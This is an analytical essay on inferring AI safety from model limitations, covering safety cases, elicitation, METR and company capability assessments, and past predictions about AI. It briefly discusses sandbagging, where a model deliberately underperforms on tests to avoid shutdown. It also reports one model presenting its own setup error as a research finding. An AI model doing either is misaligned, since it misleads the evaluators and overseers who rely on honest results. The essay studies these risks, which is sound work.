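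Byrnes's theory is also hard to test on current AI. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* went back to him after finding that Claude Code had become far more capable while remaining friendly. That is good news about language models, but on Byrnes's account it is no evidence about a system that doesn't learn by imitation. By the same reasoning, the weaknesses of language models are no evidence about such a system either.

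LeCun and Byrnes therefore agree about what language models lack but disagree about the risk, because they disagree about whether engineers can write safe objectives for the next kind of system. The limits of language models reduce the risk only until someone builds something better. While still at Meta, LeCun told a World Economic Forum audience that something new would emerge within three to five years. Anyone who cites his list of missing abilities to call the risk low for the next ten years has to assume either that his research will fail or that his guardrails will work.

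## How developers use inability as evidence of safety

AI companies also argue from what their models can't do when they decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. Theirs is the most careful version of the argument. They name a particular harm, so people can check premise 4, and they test premise 1 on a particular model. Premise 3 has to hold only until the next round of tests. Their version doesn't need premise 2, because a low score counts the same whatever caused it.

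Developers can use inability as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies them to catastrophes caused by AI. *Safety Cases* defines an *inability argument* as a claim that a system is safe because it could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if someone published its weights and removed every restriction. A developer who says that monitoring would stop the model is making a *control* argument, while one who says that the model could do the harm but reliably won't is arguing from *trustworthiness*.

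### From a harm to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through an inability argument for cyberattacks. With the margin and time limit that Clymer and colleagues recommend, it has seven steps:

1. *Name a harm.* Someone with no technical training uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical infrastructure, such as a water company's control system.
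2. *Work out which abilities the harm needs.* The model has to help find a flaw and then help write an attack that uses it.
3. *Choose tests that stand in for those abilities.* Nobody can let a model loose on a real water supply, so testers use *proxy tasks*. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system, and a program can mark the result.
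4. *Draw out the model's best performance.* Testers refine the prompts, add tools and a scaffold, and fine-tune the model on worked solutions until more effort brings little improvement. Researchers call this *elicitation*.
5. *Compare the result with a threshold.* Testers estimate how well untrained people and apprentice security workers would do on the same exercises with only a web search. The argument fails if the model lifts an untrained person to the apprentice's level.
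6. *Add a margin.* Testers also set easier versions of the task to see how far the model is from the dangerous one.
7. *Set a date for retesting.* The finding covers a stated period, and anyone who wants to rely on it for longer has to test again.

Most of these steps replace a claim that nobody can test directly with a testable one, and each replacement relies on an assumption. Step 3 assumes that a model that fails the exercises would also fail against a real water company. That is reasonable if the exercises are easier than the real attack, but if they are merely different, failing them is much weaker evidence.

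Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest attacks that would do unacceptable harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This works only if models and people find the same tasks difficult, and they do only roughly. GPT-5 always failed some of METR's tasks and always passed others that take people just as long. A developer who tests only one easy attack may therefore miss one that is harder for people but that the model can help with.

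Tests also can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of. The template therefore has the developer watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm might occur before the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model.

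Companies now test for a single harm in several ways. For biological weapons, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with automated questions, sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and two *uplift trials*, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it. Uplift trials come closest to measuring the harm, but they are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as a terrorist would.

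### Weak elicitation and later scaffolds

Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A single success proves the ability, but a failure may be the testers' fault. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues considered fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best safeguard against mistaking the testers' failure for the model's inability. If a model still fails at a task after training on examples of people doing it, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability. They considered failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries.

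Fine-tuning can still miss an ability if there are too few examples, the training goes wrong, or the model could do the task in a way the demonstrators didn't use. Goemans and colleagues add that a government may have a secret collection of software flaws to train on, which would give it better results than any outside tester could get. They also discuss *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to avoid being shut down. In 2024, they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this.

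The testers may not want to find the ability. Goemans and colleagues warn that a company eager to release a model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. Outside reviewers can check the choice of tasks and read the records of individual attempts, but only if the company gives them access.

Even thorough testers can use only the scaffolds that exist at the time. Clymer and colleagues don't expect testers to find the best scaffold for a task, and point out that chain of thought greatly improved existing models. Many such techniques improve performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so a model that falls just short of a threshold could cross it six months later with the same weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can follow progress in scaffolds and withdraw the model in time. If the weights are published, the only protection is for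 the model to fall far enough below the threshold that later techniques can't close the gap, and nobody knows how far that is.

### Tests the model passes

Failing an easy test is stronger evidence of a model's inability than failing a hard one. Once the model passes the easy test, testers need a harder one to measure how much more it can do.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not set a limit. It wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. Mythos Preview had already reached the top of the range METR could measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

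METR still judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects at the frontier of AI. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model had also chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Overall, the results looked like a normal step along the existing trend. These are sensible reasons, but unlike a failed test, they require a tester to judge how much a few bad choices would matter over several weeks of work, and another tester might reasonably judge differently.

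Scores can also depend on how testers treat cheating. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if rule-breaking attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered neither figure robust.

As tests have become less informative, METR has relied more on what companies tell it. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's September release, mainly using background knowledge of earlier models and information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a small number of its own tests, for which it had ten business days. Anthropic then reported that the model's effect on the speed of its AI research was in line with current trends, and that METR's findings agreed. This agreement is some evidence, because METR could have objected,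 but it is weaker than two independent measurements would be, because much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic.

### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written inability arguments into their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets *capability thresholds*, each tied to a higher level of protection. Anthropic explained in 2025 that the higher level applies if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The policy therefore requires the margin in step 6 and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Critics who call AI harmless because nobody has demonstrated a dangerous ability put that burden on those who say it is dangerous.

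In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer cite inability as evidence that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, was safe. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical training in obtaining, producing or deploying such a weapon. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, to be far enough below the threshold, although it was somewhat better than earlier models at the proxy tasks used to test for this ability. Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried.

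Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger protections, so it released the model with them as a precaution, although it had not found that the model had crossed the threshold. The protections included separate language models that screened inputs and outputs for information useful in making biological weapons, and limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's servers, to make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic could remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

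Anthropic also observed that it takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as the model gets close to it. An inability argument therefore usually stops working some time before the model becomes dangerous, when testing can no longer show which side of the threshold the model is on. A company that waits for proof of danger will probably act too late. Anthropic began preparing its protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, so it could release the model on time.

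OpenAI reached the same point with cyberattacks in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework reserves the level "Critical" for the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that, after internal tests and expert assessments of its forthcoming model Astra, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities." Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and would test the model further before any release. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

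The doubt lasted less than a month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction.

The two episodes show why "cannot rule out" deserves attention even though it is not a finding of danger. With Opus 4, the company took a precaution while the question was still open, and with Astra, the statement came 25 days before a positive finding. Both companies were judging their own products, and both reached conclusions that cost them money or delayed them, which makes those conclusions easier to believe. But the episodes don't show that companies always speak up when an argument fails, because outsiders would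 rarely hear about the cases where they didn't.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, but that developers would need other arguments once models crossed dangerous thresholds. Clymer and colleagues rated the usefulness of inability arguments for very powerful AI as "weak", because a system that could automate half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. For example, a system that can find software flaws for a programmer to fix can also find them for a thief to exploit.

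When developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, they argue from its safeguards and behavior instead. Confidence in those can fall even if the model's abilities don't change. In the report it published with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of a model causing a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions as "low", up from "very low", and cited recent incidents during cybersecurity tests as the reason.

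### Claude Mythos 5.2 and AI research

The claim that AI systems cannot fully automate AI research and development still stands. This matters because a system that could do so might soon develop the other abilities that AI systems lack. On 9 November, METR (2026) published its view that Claude Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be capable of full automation, but said it was uncertain.

METR assessed Mythos 5.2 using access through Anthropic's API, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It found the model substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a program can check. Much of the evidence came from a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. This was rapid improvement in the measurable part of AI research, but doubts about full automation mostly concern other parts, such as choosing what to investigate,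 where METR had seen Mythos 5 make mistakes in June.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of its benefit, despite running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. The study is more relevant than most benchmarks because it directly tests a whole research project. However, it uses only one human technique for comparison, and an agent might do much better or worse against another.

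The claim has several weaknesses. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication, and Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version. METR also had much less information than it had for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In that assessment, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. Readers therefore can't check the reasoning and have to decide how far to trust METR.

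METR used a more transparent format in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was still short of a similar threshold. METR separately graded the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement, so readers can tell when it agrees with a claim that the company has not properly supported. It found no problem serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion.

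The word "fully" also makes the claim about Mythos 5.2 narrower than it sounds. METR's assessment at Anthropic had already found progress about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to three times as fast. If the worry is that AI will progress faster than people can make it safe, partial automation may be enough for that to happen. METR's finding about Mythos 5.2 would then offer little reassurance, even if correct, because full automation is a higher threshold than the harm requires.

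### How long a finding lasts

Clymer and colleagues want every safety case to cover a limited period, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how long that can be. Let *h* be the best current time horizon, *H* the horizon at which the harm becomes possible, and *d* the time in which horizons double. If the trend continues, the time left is

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the threshold is 64 hours and horizons double every four months. The threshold is two doublings away, so the finding that AI falls short of it will hold for about eight months at most, unless progress slows. Errors in these estimates can shorten that considerably.

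| Situation | Doublings left | Months per doubling | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 2 | 4 | 8 months |
| The true horizon is twice the measured one | 1 | 4 | 4 months |
| Progress becomes twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 4 months |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 2 months |

A factor-of-two error is not large for this kind of measurement. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview was 55 hours. A model with that horizon would pass 64 hours in less than a month at the same rate, so the uncertainty in a single measurement can be almost as large as a margin of two doublings.

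The calculation applies to the best model available. An individual model improves more slowly than that after its release, because only better scaffolds and further fine-tuning can extend its abilities. But companies keep releasing new models, and a finding about an old one doesn't apply to them. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the biological threshold, which may well still be true, but three months later it could not make the same judgement about Opus 4.

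Testers can try to assess the risks of later models in advance. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating beyond human control. It then checked this conclusion on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated a time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend. METR also found no important change in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. Such a forecast needs these conditions because a new training method could break the trend it relies on.

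A company has to retest well before the calculated date because it also needs time to respond. If testing takes one month and building stronger safeguards takes three, a company with eight months left should start retesting after four.

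## When arguments from limitations were right and when they were wrong

Every few months, developers retest their claims about what a model can't do. Critics seldom revisit their claims about what AI in general can't do, but some of those claims are old and specific enough to compare with what happened.

A few people have publicly reviewed their own predictions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks reviews in mid-2026 the forecasts he made as a roboticist who thought people in his field were overselling it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts a three-year bet about image generators with a reader called Vitor. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, a foundation that makes puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI, describes how one of the foundation's own expectations proved wrong. The table also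 includes claims by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and Lu, Gurevych, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, who studied language models in 2024.

| Who and when | Limit named | Period covered | Outcome so far | What closed the gap or kept it open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 | Splitting atoms can't supply power | None given | Wrong: first reactor in 1942 | Neutrons and chain reactions |
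| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972 | Explicit rules can't capture common sense | None given | Right about rule-based AI | Networks that learn from data avoided the problem |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Until 2028 | Very likely to hold | Unusual situations still need human help |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Until 2028 | Very likely to hold | No single task works reliably yet |
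| Vitor, 2022 | Image generators can't combine objects as described | Until June 2025 | Lost the bet | Better models of the same general kind |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | Larger language models won't gain complex reasoning | None given | Wrong as a guide to later models | Training aimed at reasoning |
| ARC Prize, 2026 | AI needs more moves than people to master an unfamiliar game | None given | Wrong within six months | A stronger model that kept its earlier reasoning |

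### Rutherford and Dreyfus

Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus, so few people were better placed to judge its uses. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". At the time, physicists were firing protons at nuclei. A proton that hit could release far more energy than it carried, but nuclei are tiny and repel protons, so nearly all the protons missed. If one proton in a million hit a nucleus, and each hit released 100 times the energy of one proton, the experiment would return a ten-thousandth of the energy put into it.

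The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could produce four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be enough neutrons to split every atom in about half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard didn't yet know of an element that behaved like this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later.

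Rutherford's reasoning is still correct for protons. His mistake was to generalize from the failings of one method to every possible method, as Minsky and Papert did when they guessed at the limits of deeper networks.

In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus attacked the main AI method of the time, in which programmers wrote down knowledge as explicit rules. A rule such as "if it is raining, take an umbrella" has exceptions for people who are driving, already wet, or going for a swim. A programmer can add rules for these, but the new rules have exceptions too. Dreyfus thought people cope because living in the world gives them a practical sense of what matters in a situation, which they can't write out as rules.

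AI researchers at the time mostly scorned Hubert Dreyfus's claim that hand-written rules could not give a machine common sense. The most determined attempt to prove him wrong, the Cyc project, began in 1984. Its staff spent decades entering millions of statements of common sense without producing a machine that had it. Language models now handle most everyday common-sense questions, and nobody wrote the rules for them. Dreyfus's claim about rules therefore still stands, although the gap in ability that he used as evidence has largely closed.

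Hubert Dreyfus was less successful when he turned to neural networks. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. Models trained on human text have made a lot of progress without either.

### The fox and the lipstick

In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects named in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The missing ability is called *compositionality*, which roughly means building or understanding a whole from its parts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long regarded it as the main obstacle for neural networks. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, he explains that this is mostly what he means when he says AI has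 hit a wall.

Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors, perhaps within months. Vitor replied that the errors came from the lack of an internal model of the world and that the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence. They bet $100. On 1 June 2025, the best available generator would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail.

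| Date | Generator | Prompts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, marked by Alexander himself |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 |

In the last round, every picture was right at the first attempt, so ChatGPT 4o didn't need its other nine tries.

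In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet as written but denies that this settled the problem of compositionality. Astral Codex Ten provides some evidence for Marcus's view. When Alexander asked for a picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a given headline and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth, the model got some of the details wrong. Alexander compares the model to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, and expects the problem to go away when models can draw one part at a time and check it against the prompt.

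The outcome of the bet does refute Vitor's diagnosis. He had observed a real failure, attributed it to a deep deficiency, and therefore expected the failure to last. Image generators then stopped failing in this way without anyone building a general intelligence. People who rely on Premise 2 make the same mistake when they accept an explanation of a gap because it sounds fundamental, without any independent reason to think it is right.

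### Three generations of puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system deals with something new. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be, for instance, that every blue shape drops to the bottom. Memorised facts hardly help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private test scored 97% and 98%.

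| Version | Launch | Early scores | Best official score by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 0% for plain language models, under 10% for reasoning systems | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 100% |

In the latest figures, from ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the highest score on all three versions of the benchmark, tied for first on the oldest.

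For years the first version of the ARC-AGI test was good evidence for sceptics. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version three months later and said that general intelligence "still needs new ideas". The best score in its own contest that year was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest got 91%, with a program that anyone can download and run offline.

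The third version is the set of puzzle games on which Rodionov compared scaffolds. Players have to discover the goal as well as the rules. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve all of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. By 2 September GPT-6 Astra was scoring close to 100%.

Part of that rise came from outside the model. ARC Prize normally lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7% under that rule. It scored 99.9%, for about $7,000 less, with a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compacted long histories. The same two changes had already tripled the older GPT-5.6's score in July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Anyone who judged GPT-5.6's abilities by its official score would have underestimated them by a factor of three,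 because the official test didn't use settings that ordinary users could turn on.

The people who built the games were also surprised, because they had expected that AI might learn to win but would need many more moves than a person to work out how. Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize does not consider this general intelligence, and said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove it. Unlike most jobs, the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals.

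### A thousand experiments

In August 2024 Lu, Gurevych, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues published a study of *emergent abilities*, which larger language models showed without being trained for them. Some people feared that dangerous abilities might appear in the same way. Moul (2024) reports in *AI Models Like ChatGPT Do Not Pose An "Existential Threat" To Humanity* that, in more than 1,000 experiments, the researchers found they could explain the supposed emergent abilities by three ordinary ones: picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, remembering training text, and skill with language. On a test of reasoning about social situations, for example, models that seemed to understand people were applying patterns they had been shown.

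Tayyar Madabushi concluded that the fear of a model doing something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous is not valid." He added that regulating AI over perceived existential threats would be premature. The team thought larger models were very unlikely to gain complex reasoning.

About a month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which did far better on PlanBench than any earlier model. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because OpenAI had deliberately trained o1-preview to reason. The ability was neither emergent nor a surprise to its makers. The study had examined only whether dangerous abilities arise by accident as models grow, and found little sign that they do. It couldn't show which abilities developers would add on purpose, and they were already working hard on reasoning because customers would pay for it.

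Gurevych drew a narrower conclusion than her colleague. She said that the evidence did not support claims that complex thinking skills linked to particular threats were emerging, and that other risks deserved study. Her statement has held up much better than the advice on regulation, which depended on a forecast the experiments couldn't provide.

### Taxis with people behind them

Brooks's record is the best available evidence that a sceptic can be right for a long time. In 2018, when car companies were promising driverless taxis within a few years, he predicted that they would not operate in as many as 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the largest operator, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks expects it to reach ten, but can't see how it could go from ten to 50 in 2027. Waymo also stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety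 incidents.

Most of the remaining difficulty comes from rare situations. Suppose something happens once in a million miles, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a burst water main. A fleet has to drive about three million miles to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. Something ten times as rare takes ten times as many miles. A car can therefore handle 99.9% of its trips quite early, while most of the situations it can't handle are still unknown to its engineers.

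Waymo uses people to handle these cases. Brooks counts three groups of them. One talks to passengers, another can send a car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that is dead because the power is out, and a third, made up of casual workers, closes doors that passengers have left open. Because of this help, he doesn't accept that truly driverless taxis have arrived. His list still puts a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points no earlier than 2032, though a passenger in San Francisco might reasonably say that one has existed for some time.

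Brooks is right if the question is whether a car can drive without human judgement. The passenger has the better answer about the effects on taxi drivers or other people in the street, since the cars are on the road either way. Arguments that infer low risk from a missing ability are usually about effects, so it matters to them whether a remote crew can help. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) proposes the rate of human intervention as the key measure for the years to 2036. The measure is useful because it can show gradual change without requiring a definition of "driverless".

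### Robots in real homes

Brooks has been right about household robots, with no such dispute over words. He predicted that a robot able to get around almost any US home would not appear before 2026, even as a laboratory demonstration. Brooks, one of whose companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, had seen none by the middle of that year. The humanoid robots in promotional films move through what he calls movie sets, with wide clear paths and nobody else there. No robot can reliably help an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet. Delivery robots still need people to load and unload them, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

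He attributes this partly to a lack of funding. In 2018 he assumed that governments would see the coming shortage of care workers and fund the research, but they did not. The writer Sarah Constantin made the opposite error when she argued in April 2023 that AI was not on track to acquire what makes human intelligence special. She withdraws that argument in *Rethinking AI*, and the mistake she describes in most detail is economic. She had thought that robots trained with AI would never be profitable and that no serious investor would back them, but investors then put $675 million into a single company, Figure AI. She now thinks that objections like "too expensive" and "too weird" don't hold for long when the potential reward is large enough.

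Constantin kept one part of her old view, that mastering the physical world requires contact with it. She doubts that papers and manuals contain enough information for an AI to design hardware that works the first time, and she was willing to bet that no new drug would reach clinical trials without laboratory tests before the animal tests. Brooks's record is consistent with this view, since robotics has received funding but the robots are still slow to arrive.

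### The first-step fallacy

People who expect every gap to close soon can also be badly wrong. Dreyfus called their mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. They assume that an approach that succeeds early will eventually reach the goal, but it can make real progress and still never get there.

The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, and the program that did it, IBM's Deep Blue, was of little use for anything else. Promises about driverless cars were also premature, because a car that can drive on a clear road can still handle few rare situations. Even Alexander, who won the image bet, expected progress too soon. He declared victory after three months, but independent judges gave him only one prompt out of five. Metaculus' *In 2023, will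 an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) records that forecasters put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90%. The generators got two prompts right, one fewer than he needed. Vitor also recalled Alexander's mistaken suggestion in 2020 that language models with 100 trillion weights would exist by about 2022.

The two sides of the image bet looked at the same pictures and disagreed about what they meant. One took the errors as a sign of a permanent barrier, while the other took the improvement as a sign that the problem was nearly solved. Solving it took three years. It is hard to tell from early results alone whether a limitation will last, but it helps to look at whether the same kind of improvement keeps removing the errors that remain. This happened with each new generation of image models. In chess, the improvements of 1997 produced only a better chess program,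 so anyone who expected them to lead to general intelligence would have been disappointed.

### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. A sceptic who cited the first figure had accurate evidence about the agents available at the time, but that evidence was out of date about a year later.

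The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

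Some of the mistakes were elementary. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a graph with too much information on it, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's house style. The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than on work that needed judgement. A second round in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again no model met the standard.

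The model that matched professionals on two in five freelance projects was not good enough for Epoch. Freelance projects usually come with a written brief and all the necessary files, because the client is dealing with a stranger. An employee has to pick up much of this information from colleagues and past work. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement, and it fits Patel's complaint that models can't learn his preferences. METR's staff reached a similar conclusion about tasks that need research judgement.

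Epoch's result also looks more uniform than it was. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once models can do it, models will fail all the remaining tasks however much they improve.

### Which claims people remember

The historical record is also selective. Rutherford's remark is famous because it was so wrong. Physicists have dismissed many other ideas for producing energy, and people rarely repeat the dismissals that turned out to be right. Astral Codex Ten claims that whenever people have called something impossible for AI without "real understanding", AI has gone on to do it. But people tend to notice such claims only once they have been refuted, and treat the ones that still hold as common knowledge about computers. Sceptics keep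 an equally one-sided list of broken promises about thinking machines and self-driving cars.

The wording of a claim also affects its chances. A claim with no end date can be refuted but never confirmed. Of the four such claims in the table, three have failed and the fourth is really about a method. Two of the three claims with dates have held so far. Brooks's wording, "no earlier than 2028", favours a sceptic because the claim fails only if the technology arrives early. These seven cases are a poor basis for calculating a success rate because they are well known mainly for making good stories.

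Other claims are too vague to score. The day after GPT-6 Astra's release, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and the best results where answers can be checked. Epoch's test results are consistent with this. But "loads of problems" could describe an agent that failed 20% of freelance projects or one that failed 90%. Brooks forecast that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories about the end of deep learning, which could come true whatever happened to deep learning itself.

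Alexander and Vitor avoided this by agreeing on the prompts, the number of attempts, the pass mark, the date and a judge, though people still argued over whether a basketball was red or orange. Being this precise also meant that the five prompts tested something much narrower than the disagreement that led to the bet.

### What separates the two groups

Developers overcome most limitations by trial and error, so their speed depends on how many attempts they can make and whether they can tell which ones worked. A program that marks an answer in one second can mark 86,400 a day on a single machine, while an expert who needs an hour for each can mark about eight. This difference of roughly ten thousand to one favours progress in puzzles, mathematics and code over graphic design or research planning. Reinforcement learning increases that advantage because it needs a score for every attempt.

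Attempts at physical tasks are slow. A robot that takes five minutes to make a bed can practise at most 288 times a day, and someone has to unmake the bed after each attempt. Developers can run more robots or use a simulation, but robots cost money and break, and a simulation helps only as far as it resembles a real bedroom. For driverless taxis, the attempts that would be most useful for training are also the rarest and most dangerous.

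Gaps in AI abilities also close sooner when something outside the model can supply what is missing. Preserved reasoning did this for the ARC-AGI-3 games and lowered the cost. Waymo's remote staff do it for taxis, but paying them limits how fast the service can grow. Neither saved text nor remote advice helps an elderly person who needs to be lifted out of bed.

The reliability a task requires matters just as much. Unreliable systems become useful much earlier when people can discard the failures and keep one success. Vitor's bet allowed ten attempts at each picture, so a generator that gets a scene right only 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of getting it right at least once. By contrast, a taxi that handled 99.9% of its trips safely would still have a thousand failures per million trips, which no city would accept. AutoGPT failed because its tasks needed many steps to go right in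 a row.

| Case | Cheap to check | Help from outside the model | Needs physical work | One success in many is enough | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes | Yes, cheap | No | No | Closed in under six months |
| Image bet | Fairly | Not needed | No | Yes | Closed in three years |
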